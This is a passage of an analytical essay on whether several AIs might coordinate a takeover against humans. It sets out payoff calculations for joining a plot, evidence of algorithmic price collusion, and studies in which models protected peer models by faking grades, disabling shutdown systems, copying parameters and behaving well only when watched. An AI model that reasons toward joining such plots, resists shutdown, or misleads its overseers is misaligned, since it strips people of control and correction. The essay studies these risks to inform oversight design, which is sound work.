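If *r* is 0.15 and the chance of success is 50%, an AI would join one partner but not four, so fragmentation protects people. If *r* is 0.5, the AI never joins in any of these cases. If *r* is 0.001, it joins in all of them, and at a 10% chance of success people would need more than 100 AIs to deter it. No antitrust policy could produce 100 frontier developers, so the value of loyalty may matter far more than the number of providers.

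The number of AIs also affects *q*. Suppose each of an AI's partners has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, any report stops it, and an unreported plot succeeds 80% of the time. If the partners decide independently, *q*/*n* falls from 0.36 with two AIs to about 0.005 with 20. If the partners' lineages are so close that they all make the same decision, *q*/*n* with 20 AIs is 0.036, about seven times as high. Different lineages could therefore help even when every AI is misaligned, because it is more likely that one of them will report the rest.

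A takeover plot may not need every AI to join. Suppose two of five AIs run the power stations and chip factories, and have a 30% chance of taking over by themselves. If the plotters share the gains equally, each of the two can expect 0.15 of the total, more than the 0.10 it would get from a plot by all five with a 50% chance. Drexler's condition that one refusal should defeat the whole plan is therefore important. It may not hold when a different AI controls each essential sector, because a few of them may have enough power to act without the others.

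Loyalty is also worth less to an AI that expects the others to rebel. An AI that values loyalty at 0.15 while people remain in control would refuse to join four others in a plot if joining were worth 0.10 to it. But if the other four will go ahead anyway, with a 50% chance of success, and will give it nothing if they win, staying quietly loyal is worth only 0.075, so the AI does better by joining. If it could stop the plot by reporting it, loyalty would again be worth 0.15. People would therefore need a way for AIs to report one another, and would have to act on the reports quickly.

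### What the calculation leaves out

The shares would probably not be equal. Suppose a plot by five AIs has a 50% chance of success and each AI values loyalty at 0.08. With equal shares, joining is worth 0.10 to each. If the strongest demands 60% of the winnings and leaves 10% for each of the others, joining is worth only 0.05 to the weaker four, so they refuse. A large gap in ability might therefore prevent a plot, unless the strongest AI could succeed without partners.

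The weaker AIs would also have to trust the strongest to keep its promise after people had lost power, when no court could enforce it. If each expected a 50% chance of betrayal, joining would be worth half as much. Yudkowsky suggests that superintelligent AIs could solve this problem by building a new system they all trusted to carry out the agreement. They would need to verify the new system's goals, which people can't yet do for current models.

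Shared values make joining a plot against people more attractive, because an AI loses less when a partner gets part of the gains. If five AIs would split the gains equally and each values its partners' shares half as much as its own, a plot with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.30 of the total gains to each, instead of 0.10. An AI that cared about people would count their loss of control as a harm, which could outweigh what it gained by joining.

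A fifth of the winnings may also be worth less than a fifth of the whole to an AI, or much more. Suppose an AI has modest goals, so that a fifth is worth 0.9 of the whole to it. A plot with a 50% chance of success is then worth 0.45. But people could also give such an AI the little it wants in return for its loyalty.

An AI that fears replacement has less to gain from staying loyal. Developers replace their models every few months, so a misaligned AI may expect to achieve little by waiting. Developers can try to reduce this fear. For example, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's written principles for Claude promise to try to preserve the parameters of retired models. That promise might reassure an AI that mainly wanted to survive, but not one that wanted to change the world and expected to remain in storage.

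### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists have the clearest evidence that separately owned algorithms can cooperate without anyone telling them to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and learned only by trial and error.

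With two sellers, profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable. Profits rose 64% of the way with three sellers and 56% with four. More sellers weakened cooperation, as Drexler would expect, but didn't end it.

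In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found signs of the same effect among German petrol stations. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just making each station better at setting prices.

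Language models can reach high prices much faster than the programs in Calvano's experiment, which needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although the instructions didn't mention cooperation. Small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions affected how high prices rose, and the models' written plans often included avoiding price wars.

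These results show that AIs can cooperate without communicating or having the same owner. They also reveal a gap in competition law, because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, and these programs made none.

Experiments with pricing programs are weak evidence about takeover, however. The programs made money for their owners, as asked, at customers' expense. A takeover would require AIs to act against their owners as well. Pricing programs also get thousands of chances to learn, can see one another's prices and can punish a rival the next day. AIs planning a takeover might get only one attempt, with no practice and no way to recover from a mistake. They would also need to coordinate many different actions, whereas two sellers only have to keep one price high. Yudkowsky's argument is about AIs clever enough to cooperate without practice, which these experiments can't test.

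### Whether models protect one another

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model would protect another model it was supposed to check. They gave a model a job at an imaginary company, such as grading another AI or clearing files from a server. Doing the job properly would cause the other AI to be shut down or deleted, and the instructions never asked the model to protect it.

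All eight models protected the other AI in some cases, by giving it false grades, disabling the shutdown system, copying its parameters to another server, or following the rules only when they believed people were watching. They protected an AI more if it had cooperated with them before. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown system for such an AI in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse openly and argue that the other AI deserved an appeal.

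The researchers don't know why the models did this. They suggest role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm or a real motive to preserve other AIs as possible explanations. The wording of a test can also strongly affect the results. Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed to save themselves when their instructions did not stress the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the study of peer preservation, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language.

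*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models and found the same general pattern, but not always the same rates. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. The four models in that test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

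This makes the behaviour look more like misplaced kindness than loyalty among AIs. An alliance against people would require AIs to favour each other over people, and this comparison found no such preference. A lenient checker is still dangerous, whatever its reasons, because it could leave a misaligned model running.

The replication does not clearly show how more capable models would behave. Larger Qwen models generally protected other AIs less than smaller ones did. Allowing more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective.

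The original tests also provide little evidence about how AIs treat rival models. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up study by the same researchers, reports that the other AI in those tests belonged to the same model family unless otherwise specified. The follow-up also included AIs from other families. A Gemini model that protects another Gemini model might not do the same for Claude.

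Self-preference is a separate reason not to let a model check closely related models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that language models rate their own text more highly than text by other models or by people, apparently because they recognise it. A checker from another developer should be less prone to this bias, even if it makes many of the same factual mistakes. The finding that past cooperation makes models more protective also suggests keeping a checker from building up a working history with the model it checks.

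To test Yudkowsky's prediction more directly, researchers would have to give a model something to gain by helping a rival developer's model against people. They could vary the gain, the number of models involved and the reward for reporting the others, and see whether the model's choices followed the incentives in the calculation above. They would also need to hide from the model that it was being tested.
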